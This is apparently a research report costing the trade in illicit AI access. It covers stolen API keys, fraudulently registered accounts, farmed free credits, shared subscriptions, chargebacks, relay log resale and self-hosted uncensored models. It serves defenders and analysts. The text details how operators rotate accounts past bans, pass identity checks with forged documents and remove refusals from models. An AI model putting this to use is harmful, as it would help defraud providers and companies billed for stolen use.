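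That valuation is too low because the software prices every token at the cheaper input rate. Sysdig recalculated it at the average of the input and output rates, which assumes that half the tokens were output, and got $49,596. This is probably too high. The average request used about 16,700 tokens, far more than most answers contain, so most of those tokens must have been input. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens, the total would be about $25,000.

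The breakdown by model is more revealing than the total. Claude models reached through Amazon accounted for $17,828 of the $21,868, and the page listed only one Amazon key. The 32 OpenAI keys provided about $4,040 between them. This table shows what k would be if every key had cost $50, a price chosen only for illustration:

| Key | Official dollars a day | Days observed | Total official dollars | k at $50 a key |
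|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key | 28,600 | 21 | 600,000 | $0.0001 |
| The Mexican developers' key | 41,000 | 2 | 82,000 | $0.0006 |
| The relay's Amazon key | 3,900 | 4.6 | 17,828 | $0.003 |
| The relay's average OpenAI key | 28 | 4.6 | 126 | $0.40 |

The relay's keys may have worked before and after the period the page covered, which would make their true k lower. Other Amazon keys may also have appeared and disappeared during those 4.6 days. But the gap between the two kinds of key is probably too wide for either possibility to close.

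Most of the keys in such a pool may therefore be poor purchases, while a few good ones supply most of the use. An analyst should therefore calculate k for the whole pool, dividing total spending on keys by total use. At $50 each, the relay's 36 keys would have cost $1,800, which makes k about $0.08. Without the Amazon key, the other 35 would have cost $1,750 for $4,040 of use, and k would have been $0.43. An average of the individual keys' values would have hidden how much the operator depended on the Amazon key.

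### The Google and Mandiant casework

The largest recent figures come from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. The findings draw on cases Mandiant handled in 2026 across several cloud and AI providers. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Some incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and the total for some reached $1 million before they cut off the intruders.

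Investigators hired by victims can examine the victims' own systems, so their cases are useful for learning how the attacks work. They are a poor basis for estimating a typical loss, because the sample contains only companies that noticed the theft and thought it serious enough to hire specialists. A business that lost $300 and just replaced its key would not appear in it.

Someone supplying stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. That is almost $2 a call. Unit 42 says that relays can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or a few cents a call at most. The calls in the Jet Night case must have been unusually large, as they can be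 when a coding agent sends much of a software project to the model with every request.

Jet Night advertises unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts believe that the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because a seller who shared one $200 subscription among four customers could charge each of them $60 and make money. Even a seller who paid full list price for model use would cover that cost if the average customer used less than about $54 worth a month. The keys that investigators traced to the service are much stronger evidence.

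The service has also announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably caused by victims revoking their keys. k does not include the cost of outages. Suppose the invented service is down for three days in a month and refunds a tenth of each customer's $60. It gives back $1,200 and saves $400 on model use, so its profit falls by $800, even if it pays no more than before for its next batch of keys. It may also lose customers. An operator can reduce the risk of outages by holding spare keys, but it has to pay for them, and their owners may revoke them before they are used.

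### Why a victim's bill is a poor measure

A bill for $1 million shows that someone used up to $1 million of AI services at list price. It doesn't show what the criminals earned. If a relay sold all that use at 1 yuan per official dollar, the usual price that Qian found, it would take in about $140,000. On a flat plan, the operator earns the same amount however much customers use. To take in $1 million in a month, Jet Night would need more than 16,000 subscribers paying $60 each. An intruder who used the key for personal projects would earn nothing from selling access.

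The bill is also a poor measure of the criminals' costs. The operator pays for the key, and the seller usually can't know how long it will last. A $50 key might lead to a bill of $126 or $600,000. The victim's final loss can also differ from the bill. METR paid nothing, and a provider may agree to cancel some of the charges, although Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse.

Adding up published bills can count the same theft twice. Kirk and Unit 42 each mention an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the theft, and they may well mean the same one. Some well-known figures are also estimates rather than bills. In September 2024, Sysdig put the cost of an attack at over $100,000 a day, but this was an estimate of what a thief could spend on the most expensive models, as was its earlier figure of $46,000.

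### Is a stolen account really worth $30?

The $30 price sometimes given for a stolen AI account is unconfirmed. It probably comes from the same relay whose statistics Sysdig captured, which in February 2025 was selling $30 passes for 30 days' use of its shared pool. A news article on CISO2CISO at the time correctly gave the price as $30 per month. Later writers seem to have turned the price of a month's access into the price of an account, though no source shows that step.

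The mistake matters because the $30 is p, the amount a customer pays the relay, while the cost formula needs a, the amount the relay pays for a key. The relay's keys provided an average of 607 official dollars each, so treating the $30 as the price of a key would give a believable but unsupported k of about $0.05.

Resale prices offer a better way to estimate a, because no operator will knowingly pay more for a key than its use will sell for. At the relay price of $0.14 per official dollar, an operator who loses a tenth of revenue in taking payment keeps about $0.126. The relay's Amazon key, which provided $17,828 of use, would have been worth up to about $2,250 to such an operator, and the average OpenAI key no more than $16. This difference shows why sellers test their stock. A seller who knows which models each key opens can charge much more for the valuable ones, while a buyer who doesn't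 know will offer closer to the average.

These upper limits vary widely because sellers' discounts do. One reseller in Pillar Security's study offered 40% to 60% off, and so received $0.40 to $0.60 per official dollar. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90%, which leave $0.10 to $0.30. Pogorelec reports that another reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for the Chinese model GLM when the official price was $1.12, which is less than $0.05 per official dollar. But GLM is an open-weight model, so the reseller could have been running it on cheap hardware, and the price is weak evidence about the cost of stolen keys.

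### What infected computers supply

Data from infected computers gives some idea of how easily criminals can replace a revoked key. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines a batch of infostealer data that a vendor released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Vendors give away such samples to attract paying subscribers.

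The researchers searched the files for AI service login data. They found only 24 API keys that still worked, about one for every 245 machines, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Session tokens were much more common. The files contained 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of these tokens had not expired. A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI. Of these and the ordinary web tokens in the batch, 1,843 had not expired.

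Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on what counts as AI-related. Google tokens were on 4,144 machines, but Google uses the same login for all its services, so many of those tokens must belong to people who used it only for other things, such as email. Anthropic's tokens are more clearly AI-related, and they were on about 7% of the machines.

Even an unexpired token may not work, because the user may have logged out or an employer may have found the leak and reset the account. Some AI providers now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. The batch may also be worse than what paying subscribers receive, since a vendor has little reason to give away the best data.

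A hijacked login has to be costed differently from a stolen API key. It usually opens a personal account with a flat subscription, so the thief can use only what the plan allows, minus whatever the owner uses. This limits the daily yield b even if the owner never notices. A stolen API key with no spending cap has no such limit, so it is worth far more to a large relay. The shortage of working API keys in this batch suggests that infostealers alone would struggle to supply a relay of that size. Intrusions into company cloud accounts, where a thief can sometimes create new keys, are probably a more important source.

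### What decoy servers can show

Some operators don't need keys because they find AI servers that companies have left open to the internet. Pillar Security studied this trade with honeypots, decoy servers that look vulnerable and record whoever connects. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions at a reported average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of traffic.

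Pillar's researchers linked the machines that tested these servers to a marketplace selling access to more than 30 AI providers, and traced both to one person's alias. They had weaker evidence linking the operation to the scanning that finds the servers. Tests followed public scans by two to eight hours on average, which is consistent with an operator who runs the scanners, but also with one who reads publicly available scan results.

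The 35,000 sessions were attempts against a honeypot, or decoy, rather than actual thefts, and one program can make thousands of attempts. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate attacker who was looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases, apparently to prepare for deeper intrusions. The total therefore can't show how many real servers the marketplace was using, how many customers it had or what it earned.

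Honeypots are better at measuring how quickly attacks begin. Pillar found that attempts start within hours of a server appearing in public scan results, so a company can't count on finding its own mistake first. Honeypots can also show whether attacks are becoming more frequent, if the researchers keep the same decoys in place and tell the attackers apart.

The same formula works for an open server, but *a* is the cost of searching. If scanning and testing cost $300 a month and turn up 30 usable servers, each costs $10. The yield is harder to estimate because many of these servers run open-weight models on the victim's own hardware, so there is no bill from an AI provider. The analyst has to measure the output and estimate what a commercial provider would have charged for it. The yield will often be modest, since one company's server can answer only a limited number of requests at once.

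### When the buyer brings the key

Sometimes the seller pays nothing for model use. The seller of MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool described in Pogorelec's report on Bitsight's research, hosts no model. Buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, set a spending limit and give the tool a list of targets. The tool's dashboard listed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify that number.

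In the profit identity, this seller's u × k is zero. Revoking keys faster would directly raise Jet Night's costs but not this seller's, because the buyers have to replace the keys. It can still reduce what buyers will pay for the tool. Suppose a month of scanning is worth $100 to a buyer and uses 500 official dollars. At $0.10 per official dollar, the keys cost $50, so the buyer can pay the seller up to $50. If the price rises to $0.20, the keys cost $100 and the buyer has nothing left to pay for the tool.

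The spending limit suggests that even people using stolen keys have reason to ration them. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling keys specifically for running scanners like this one. Relays would then have to compete with hackers for keys. A hacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from one successful break-in could outbid a relay that earns $0.14 per official dollar, which would push up a for everyone else.

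## Costing fake accounts, free credits and shared subscriptions

Instead of using stolen keys, a relay operator can open accounts under false names to collect free credits, split one subscription among several customers, or pay with cards that the AI provider will be unable to charge. The provider then usually bears the loss instead of a hacked company. The access cost is still the operator's spending divided by the official dollars it obtains. But many of these accounts hold a fixed amount of credit, so an analyst can calculate the most an operator could afford to pay for one.

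### The layers of the relay market

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes suppliers who get accounts past identity checks, in addition to the merchants who sell relays their accounts, phone numbers and cards. Since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some users for photo ID and a live selfie, and these suppliers use forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check. The relay operator combines all these inputs and replaces accounts as the provider closes them. It supplies resellers, some of whom sell the access on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

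Matt Lenhard's mid-2026 investigation, *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (excerpted by skybrian), covers the retail end of the market. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a relay directory that holds a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relays he tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month. These visits show interest but don't measure sales, since one developer may visit a site every day and another may only be comparing prices.

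Both accounts depend partly on what people in the trade say. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about Lenhard's article, says its main source was a Chinese-language forum thread. Qian says she based her account of how agents recruit people to pass identity checks on informal conversations and desk research.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, that Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba was using. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A network of fake dating apps, whose AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, got its access to AI through Chinese resellers too.

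Account merchants also have customers outside AI, so they could lose all their AI business and keep trading. VPN Central's *Vietnam-linked cybercrime marketplace fuels fake account signups at scale* summarises research in which Okta and the University of Cyprus traced large numbers of suspicious registrations to marketplaces selling accounts and automation. Buyers use these for free-trial abuse, fake engagement and other scams.

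| Layer | What it supplies | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account merchants | Accounts registered in bulk | Okta's research on the marketplaces and Anthropic's records of account pools |
| Phone suppliers | Numbers for sign-up checks | Qian's description |
| Identity suppliers | Documents or people to pass identity checks | Qian's conversations and desk research |
| Card suppliers | Virtual, prepaid or stolen cards | Anthropic's records, which show the cards but not their prices |
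| Relay operators | Pooled access | Researchers' test purchases |
| Resellers | Repackaged access | Qian's earlier research on Taobao listings |

Advertisements are the weakest evidence of all, because a buyer may get nothing for the advertised price. One seller offered Okta a "created" account with an AI video service for $40, claiming that it would last longer than a hacked one and would become a paid membership when the trial ended. The seller was lying and had already been banned from BreachForums for cheating customers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, notes an increase since January in scams where sellers pretend to resell Claude access.

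### What a free credit is worth

If a new account comes with free credit worth C dollars at official prices, and the relay charges its customers a fraction r of those prices, the account brings in C × r dollars. An operator who pays more than this for the account loses money, even before payment losses.

Poison Claude, the service that Kirk found hoarding Amazon's bonus credits, advertises prices of 5% to 15% of the official rate. In July 2026 Amazon was offering $100 to new customers and another $100 to those who completed certain activities. Anthropic's own starting credit is much smaller, at $5. The table shows the revenue from each amount, including the much larger grants that providers give to start-ups:

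| Free credit | Revenue at 5% | Revenue at 10% | Revenue at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| $100 | $5 | $10 | $15 |
| $200 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| $25,000 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $3,750 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $350,000 | $17,500 | $35,000 | $52,500 |

At 10% of face value, a $5 credit brings in 50 cents, which has to cover a phone number, an email address, an internet connection that doesn't look suspicious and the merchant's profit. Only someone who can open accounts almost for free would bother, unless the account has another use after the credit runs out. A $100 credit brings in $10, and a tenth of that goes on taking payment, so the merchant can spend up to $9 on the account.

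Published prices for these accounts are rare. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), a blog post by an unnamed researcher, puts replacement Claude accounts at $7 to $20. If an account with a $100 credit cost the same, k would be between $0.07 and $0.20, so a relay charging 10% of the official price would make money only on accounts that cost less than $10. A $7 account with a $5 credit would cost $1.40 per official dollar, more than the provider charges.

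These figures assume that customers use the whole credit. If the provider closes half the accounts before anyone uses them, the operator must buy two accounts for every $100 of usable credit, and k doubles. Closing an account after the credit is gone costs the operator nothing unless it planned to keep using the account.

### Poison Claude's customers and its claims

The operators of Poison Claude accidentally left a status page public. It showed 881 users, 872 of them active, which Kirk reports as nearly 900 active users. It would be remarkable for 99% of registered users to still be using a service, so "active" may only mean that the operators have not suspended the account. The number of people who paid in a given month could be much lower.

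The operator would need a steady supply of new credits to serve that many customers. If 872 people each used $200 of credit a month at official prices, as in the earlier invented example, they would use $174,400 in total. The operator would take in $17,440 by charging 10% of the official price, and would need 1,744 new accounts a month, each with a $100 credit, or about 58 a day. If customers used an average of $20 a month, six new accounts a day would be enough. Investigators who can count new accounts could work backwards to estimate how much the customers use.

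Nobody outside the service has confirmed where its access comes from. The operators say they buy accounts that come with bonus credits. Okta considers fraudulent registration probable but did not see the accounts. A seller using stolen keys would have good reason to tell the same story, since customers may be more comfortable using unused promotional credits than having a victim billed for their use.

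There is stronger evidence that people attempt fake sign-ups in large numbers. Okta logged more than 105,000 automated attempts to register at an AI video company from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. Kirk says this happened within one month, though Okta's technical post gives dates three years apart, probably because of a misprint. Attempts cost almost nothing, and Okta doesn't say how many succeeded. The cost of an account is the total spending on registration divided by the number of accounts that reach the free credit.

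The payment company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at the AI companies it analysed. A Stripe executive told *Fortune* that free-trial abuse had more than doubled in six months (Roberts, 2026). Stripe and Okta both sell products that help companies stop such fraud, so they benefit from public concern about it, but they also see far more sign-ups than an outside researcher could.

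### Start-up grants

One $100,000 grant provides as much model use as a thousand $100 credits. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in grants, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. Okta found a service called Ecomagent that claimed to use such grants to sell unlimited access. A sample response in its documentation had an identifier typical of Google's AI platform, which fits the claim. But when Okta tested the service, none of the responses had that identifier. Ecomagent may have changed suppliers, or the sample may never have represented its normal service.

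An applicant has to look like a real company, so a grant costs more to obtain than an ordinary account. Suppose each application costs $2,000 to prepare, including a registered company and a plausible website, and one in four succeeds. Each grant then costs $8,000 on average. If it provides $100,000 of credit, k (the cost per dollar of credit) is $0.08, and a relay charging 10% of the official price makes a small profit. If it provides only $25,000, k is $0.32 and the relay loses money. The provider can also cancel a whole grant at once, so an operator needs to use a large one quickly or hold several.

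A modest discount on AI access does not prove fraud. An AI practitioner told Tech Planet, a Chinese technology outlet, that providers sell wholesale access to authorised resellers, who supply smaller companies below the retail price.

### Repackaging free access

Many AI products have a free tier, a small allowance that renews every day or month. Some programs turn a free chatbot or coding assistant into a service that other software can use. For *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched for such programs on GitHub, where developers publish code. The searches returned 5,181 repositories, or project folders. The researchers used an AI coding agent to trace where each program sent its users' requests, then checked by hand every project they kept.

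The researchers identified 513 open-source projects that drew on 64 AI services. More than half supported at least one of four free websites: DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. The researchers also checked 100 rejected repositories and found two that belonged in the study. If that rate is typical, they missed roughly 90 others among their search results, though an estimate from two cases is very uncertain.

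Most of the repositories (93.0%) date from 2026. This shows that the activity is recent, but it overstates how much new software there is. In 283 of the repositories, some of the code was older than the repository itself, and 90 shared part of their history with at least one other. Developers may also have deleted older projects before the search. Most projects attract little attention. The median repository had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the top ten held 89% of the stars.

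The researchers also found code that chooses between several accounts or switches from one to another. It appeared on 304 of 1,588 paths (19.1%), where a path is a route from a user's request to a particular AI service. An operator with enough accounts can use this code to combine many small allowances into a large one. The figure measures what the software can do, and many people who install it may have only one account. There is some evidence of commercial use, however. The maintainer of one project complained in April that operators were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using the software to serve other people. Hou and colleagues also cite a case at the coding company Kilo Code, where attackers opened thousands of accounts for the free credits and then resold the accounts or the access.

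The cost of using a renewing allowance depends on how long the account lasts. Suppose an account costs $1 to open and its free tier provides model use worth $2 a month at list price. Then k is $0.50 if the account lasts one month and $0.05 if it lasts ten. Closing accounts early therefore hurts an operator who depends on free tiers more than one who can spend a $100 credit in an afternoon.

### What free software does to entry costs

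A new operator does not have to write any software. Willison names one-api and its more actively developed offshoot, new-api, as the main relay programs. Both are legitimate products for spreading requests across a pool of keys. The blog post puts the cost of setting up a relay at about $140, mostly for a web address and a server. It includes no receipts, but the amount is plausible for a small site. At the invented service's margin of $34 per customer, five customers would cover the setup cost in a month.

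The software makes relays cheap to start but doesn't make model use cheaper. The invented service uses $40,000 of access a month at list price. Supplying that from $100 credits would take 400 new accounts a month, which would cost $2,800 at $7 each. A reliable source of cheap accounts is therefore a much bigger advantage than a better website. When newcomers can enter this easily, competition should push the relay price down towards the cost of accounts, and more of the money should go to the account merchants.

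Free software still needs maintenance, because a program that imitates a provider's website can break whenever the provider changes the site. Hou and colleagues followed 199 repositories for the three full months after the month of their creation and found that 55% received no further changes. Ten repositories accounted for 41.5% of all changes made after creation. Many small operators may therefore depend on a few developers for repairs, although anyone with the skills can copy the code and continue the work.

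### Shared subscriptions

The best-known figures for shared subscriptions come from the same blog post, in which five strangers each pay $55 a month to share a $200 Claude plan. The operator collects $275, pays Anthropic $200 and keeps $75 before bans and refunds. According to the post, accounts last one to three months and the true margin is 15% to 20% of revenue, or $41 to $55 a month.

The post is a poor source because it cites no records for these figures and misreports research that readers can check. It claims that nearly half of the providers in the study by Zhang and colleagues were selling fake models, but the study's 45.83% figure was a share of model and service combinations, which came from only three sellers. The post also refers to "GPT-5 Opus", which mistakenly combines the names of two companies' models. Qian independently describes operators who divide a $200 plan using hourly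 quotas, which confirms the practice but not the prices. Investigators could get better figures by buying places on several shared plans and recording how long each account lasts.

Until someone does, the arithmetic can at least show whether the claimed margin is possible. Suppose a replacement account costs $15 and bans arrive, on average, halfway through a month that the operator has already paid for. The operator then loses $100 of unused subscription with each account, unless the provider refunds it:

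| Average account life | Monthly profit with no refund from the provider | Monthly profit if the provider refunds the unused half-month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −$40 | $60 |
| 2 months | $17.50 | $67.50 |
| 3 months | $36.67 | $70 |

The claimed $41 to $55 lies between the two columns, so it is possible but depends heavily on what happens to the unused subscription. Customer refunds also matter, since refunding one customer for a month takes $55 of the $75. Without refunds from the provider, the operator breaks even only if accounts last about a month and a half.

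An operator can also sell a plan's capacity by use. Then k is the $200 monthly fee divided by the official dollars of use that customers get from the plan that month, so heavier use makes each official dollar cheaper. At the usual relay price of 1 yuan ($0.14) per official dollar, the operator keeps about $0.126 after payment losses and needs almost $1,600 of use a month to cover the subscription. According to the post, such a plan can provide thousands of dollars' worth. A provider can therefore raise k by lowering the usage limits, without closing any accounts.

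### Stolen cards, prepaid cards and chargebacks

Accounts opened with stolen cards cost a little more than Qian suggests, because somebody has to obtain a working card and an account that will accept it. If the two cost $30 together and the provider allows $300 of use before it discovers that the payment has failed, k is $0.10. If the provider allows a new account only $50 of unpaid use, k rises to $0.60 and the relay would do better buying free-credit accounts.

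Lenhard also describes chargebacks, in which people pay with a valid card, use the service, and then ask the bank to reverse the payment. An operator who wins 80% of these disputes still pays for the other 20%, so k is $0.20 before the cost of accounts. To make money at the usual relay price, the operator would have to win more than 87% of disputes. Each reversed payment also gives the provider and the bank a reason to refuse the next one, so this method seems better suited to a single theft than to a steady supply.

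Prepaid cards limit what the provider can collect. If a card holds $10 and the operator runs up $100 before the provider asks for payment, k is $0.10. If the provider takes payment in advance, the operator pays full price.

### A price of 1.8 cents

Lenhard's article misstates one price, and the error has spread. A seller on a price-comparison site offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which the article described as roughly "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent". The 0.13 comes from dividing 425 by 3,333, which gives yuan per dollar of credit. At the exchange rate of the time, 425 yuan was about $59, so each dollar of credit cost about 1.8 cents, and each dollar spent bought around $56 of usage.

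The mistake makes the package look like an ordinary relay offer, but it cost about an eighth of the usual price. At 1.8 cents per dollar of use, the operator keeps 1.6 cents after payment losses. To break even, it could pay no more than $1.60 for an account with a $100 credit, and a $200 subscription would have to supply more than $12,000 of use a month. A stolen key could be profitable at that price if it supplied enough use. The seller might also have been delivering a cheaper model or never have intended to honour the offer.

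Even a correctly converted price can mislead if the relay inflates its token counts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official providers. Five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. At one of them, the researchers could also see the account balance and confirmed that they had paid for the extra tokens. Suppose a customer sends 2,000 tokens to a relay charging 10% of the official price, and the relay adds 4,200. The customer pays for 6,200 tokens, so the input really costs 31% of the official price.

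The researchers could not tell whether these relays had invented the extra tokens or had added hidden text to the requests. If they had added text, the operator would have to pay for it too. Qian points to another cause of high usage that involves no dishonesty. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed for the same account, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount. Customers then use up their allowance faster, and the operator's free credits run out sooner.

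### Do operators make their money from customers' logs?

A relay can save everything that passes through it, including the customer's instructions, the model's answers and any computer code. AI companies can use these records to train their own models. Chinese developers told Qian that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. Nobody has verified the claim about profit.

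Later articles do little to strengthen the claim. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes prompts as a secondary source of revenue, but it is reporting Okta's findings, and Okta cites Qian's article on this point. Technical tests can't settle the matter either because, as Wu and colleagues note, a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers.

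The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which said in September that Chinese AI laboratories buy transcripts from third-party resellers, including relay operators, who often save exchanges without their customers' knowledge. This supports the claim that a trade in logs exists, but Anthropic gave no prices or volumes, so it does not show how many operators take part or what they earn. Anthropic is also in a dispute with the laboratories it accuses, though it can observe their use of its models, which outsiders can't.

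The price of relay access is a rough guide to what logs might sell for. A laboratory that wants Claude's answers can buy them through a relay for about $0.14 per dollar of usage at official prices, and choose its own questions. It would pay more for logs only if customers' real tasks were more useful than anything its own staff could write. That is possible for long programming sessions in which a customer corrected the model and tested the result. An operator can also sell the same logs several times, but logs from a relay that secretly substitutes a cheaper model are worth little to a buyer who wants Claude's answers.

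The invented service supplies 40,000 official dollars of use a month at a profit of $4,800. If its logs were worth one cent per official dollar, they would add $400. To earn more than the subscriptions do, the logs would have to sell for more than 12 cents per official dollar, almost the full price of relay access. The developers' claim is more believable for a relay that sells access at cost. If it charges $0.10 per official dollar, loses a tenth of that in taking payment and has a k of $0.09, it breaks even on access and any income from logs is profit.

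Qian argues that operators need the income from selling customers' logs to offer access at 5% or 10% of the official price. But a relay charging 10% can cover its access costs without selling any logs if it gets accounts with $100 of usable credit for less than $9 each. At 5%, the limit is $4.50. A very low price is therefore weak evidence that the operator sells its customers' data. An investigator would need records of the sales to estimate the income from them.

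## Costing a self-hosted model with its refusals removed

An AI company can revoke a stolen key or close a farmed account, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. This limits how far a crackdown on stolen and fraudulent access can raise criminals' costs. Once commercial access costs more than running an open-weight model that does the same job, criminals can switch, and further pressure on commercial accounts no longer raises their costs. The price at which switching makes sense depends on the task, because an open-weight model that writes good scam emails may be useless for breaking into a company's network.

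### The ceiling in official dollars

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives enough figures to estimate the ceiling for hacking. The institute matched two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models (ones that people can use only through the developer) of similar ability. It then compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Dividing the open model's cost by the closed model's gives the access cost k at which a criminal would do equally well to switch:

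| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | k at which switching pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.02 |

The invented service pays $0.10 per official dollar. The $15.17 task therefore costs it $1.52 on stolen or farmed access, compared with $6.12 on GLM-5.2, so interventions could quadruple k before the operator had a reason to switch. The $12.50 task costs it $1.25, but DeepSeek V4-Pro does it for $0.28, so an operator whose customers need only tasks like that one should have switched already.

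These ceilings leave out every task that the open model fails or solves only sometimes. They also use the developers' advertised prices. A developer with many customers can keep its machines busy all day, while a criminal with a few dozen subscribers pays for a server that often sits idle.

### What a million tokens costs

The cost of running a model on a rented server is:

Cost per million tokens = rent per hour ÷ (millions of tokens per hour when busy × share of time busy)

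A server that rents for $20 an hour and can process 20 million tokens an hour costs $1 per million tokens if it is always busy. If it is busy a tenth of the time, it processes an average of 2 million tokens an hour for the same rent, so each million costs $10.

Those numbers are close to the current price of a server with eight H100s, Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices from mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, and the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Small models need much less hardware. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists a single 96-gigabyte card at about $1.46 an hour in mid-November, with the cheapest offer at $1.00. The speeds in this table are assumptions, since the real ones depend on the model and on how much of the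 work is reading rather than writing:

| Server | Rent per hour | Million tokens per hour | Cost per million, always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, completed rentals | $21.92 | 20 | $1.10 | $2.19 | $10.96 |
| Eight H100s, advertised rate | $28.24 | 20 | $1.41 | $2.82 | $14.12 |
| One 96-gigabyte card, small model | $1.46 | 5 | $0.29 | $0.58 | $2.92 |

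Low use can therefore raise the ceiling considerably. If an operator's server sits idle enough that GLM-5.2 costs two and a half times what its developer charges, the model is about as expensive as Opus at full list price. The operator's only benefit is avoiding the provider's refusals, records and bans.

Renting eight H100s for a 720-hour month costs about $15,800 at the completed-rental price. The invented service keeps only $10,800 of its customers' payments, so it would lose money even before its other fixed costs. If the server's cost were added to F and model use cost nothing else, the service would need 330 customers to break even, compared with 59 when it bought access at $0.10. With the single card, it would need 57. WormGPT's traced income in 2023, about $6,000 a month, would not have covered the eight-H100 server either, which helps explain why the sellers of branded chatbots so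 often build on somebody else's model.

The largest open-weight models need even more hardware. Forkast puts the files of Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory takes 18 H100s, and an operator would probably rent three eight-chip servers to leave room for customers' requests. Those servers would cost about $47,000 a month, so the operator would need more than 900 customers to break even.

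Self-hosting is much easier for someone who uses the model for their own crimes. A hacker with a list of targets can rent eight H100s for ten hours, keep them busy throughout, pay $219 and stop. Self-hosting suits this kind of work better than it suits a chatbot subscription service, whose customers mostly want answers at the same times of day. Cisco Talos thought that many criminals had turned to tricking commercial models partly because uncensored ones needed too much computing power. That obstacle is shrinking, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. If rents fell by half, so would every cost in the table.

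### A catalogue of 11,598 uncensored models

Operators rarely have to pay anyone to remove a model's refusals, because other people have already done it and published the modified models. Three of the researchers behind the 2023 test purchases of criminal chatbots later counted these models. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, which held about 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installing each one to test it would have taken at least ten minutes, or more than 13 years in total.

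The researchers instead used the fact that people build models from other models. They gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and mapped which models each was built from and what data its maker had used. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as censored, then trained software to label the rest using their descriptions and the models and data connected to them. For example, a model trained on a collection of harmful text is probably uncensored even if its maker doesn't describe it that way. The software correctly labelled about 99% of models with known labels, and it classed 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

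The researchers then put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 of these models. The models answered 69% of them without a refusal, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. For requests about malicious software, the figures were 89% and 30%. These rates measure how often the models answered, so they are little evidence of whether the malicious software would work.

About three-quarters of the 11,598 models are copies of other uncensored models, compressed to run on cheaper hardware, so the number of different models is much smaller. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, but about 92% of the models had fewer than 10,000 downloads, and the ten most popular account for nearly half the total. Most of those ten are general-purpose models. Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary model that its French developer released without safety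 training, and students and companies have used it for many purposes.

Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites built on these models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Another 229 projects on GitHub used uncensored models. Most had harmless purposes, and the researchers classed only 14 as malicious, all for erotic role-play or stories. The paper's classification supports a total of 57 malicious applications, although its summary claims hundreds. Many of the 57 provide adult entertainment that is legal in many countries.

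There is less evidence from criminal forums. The researchers found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models, out of 16,106 on three forums. Twenty advertised products such as WormGPT. The other 12 explained how to build a free substitute at home, and one of these included a ready-made program. Sellers can't charge much more than the convenience is worth when their customers can find such a guide on the same forum.

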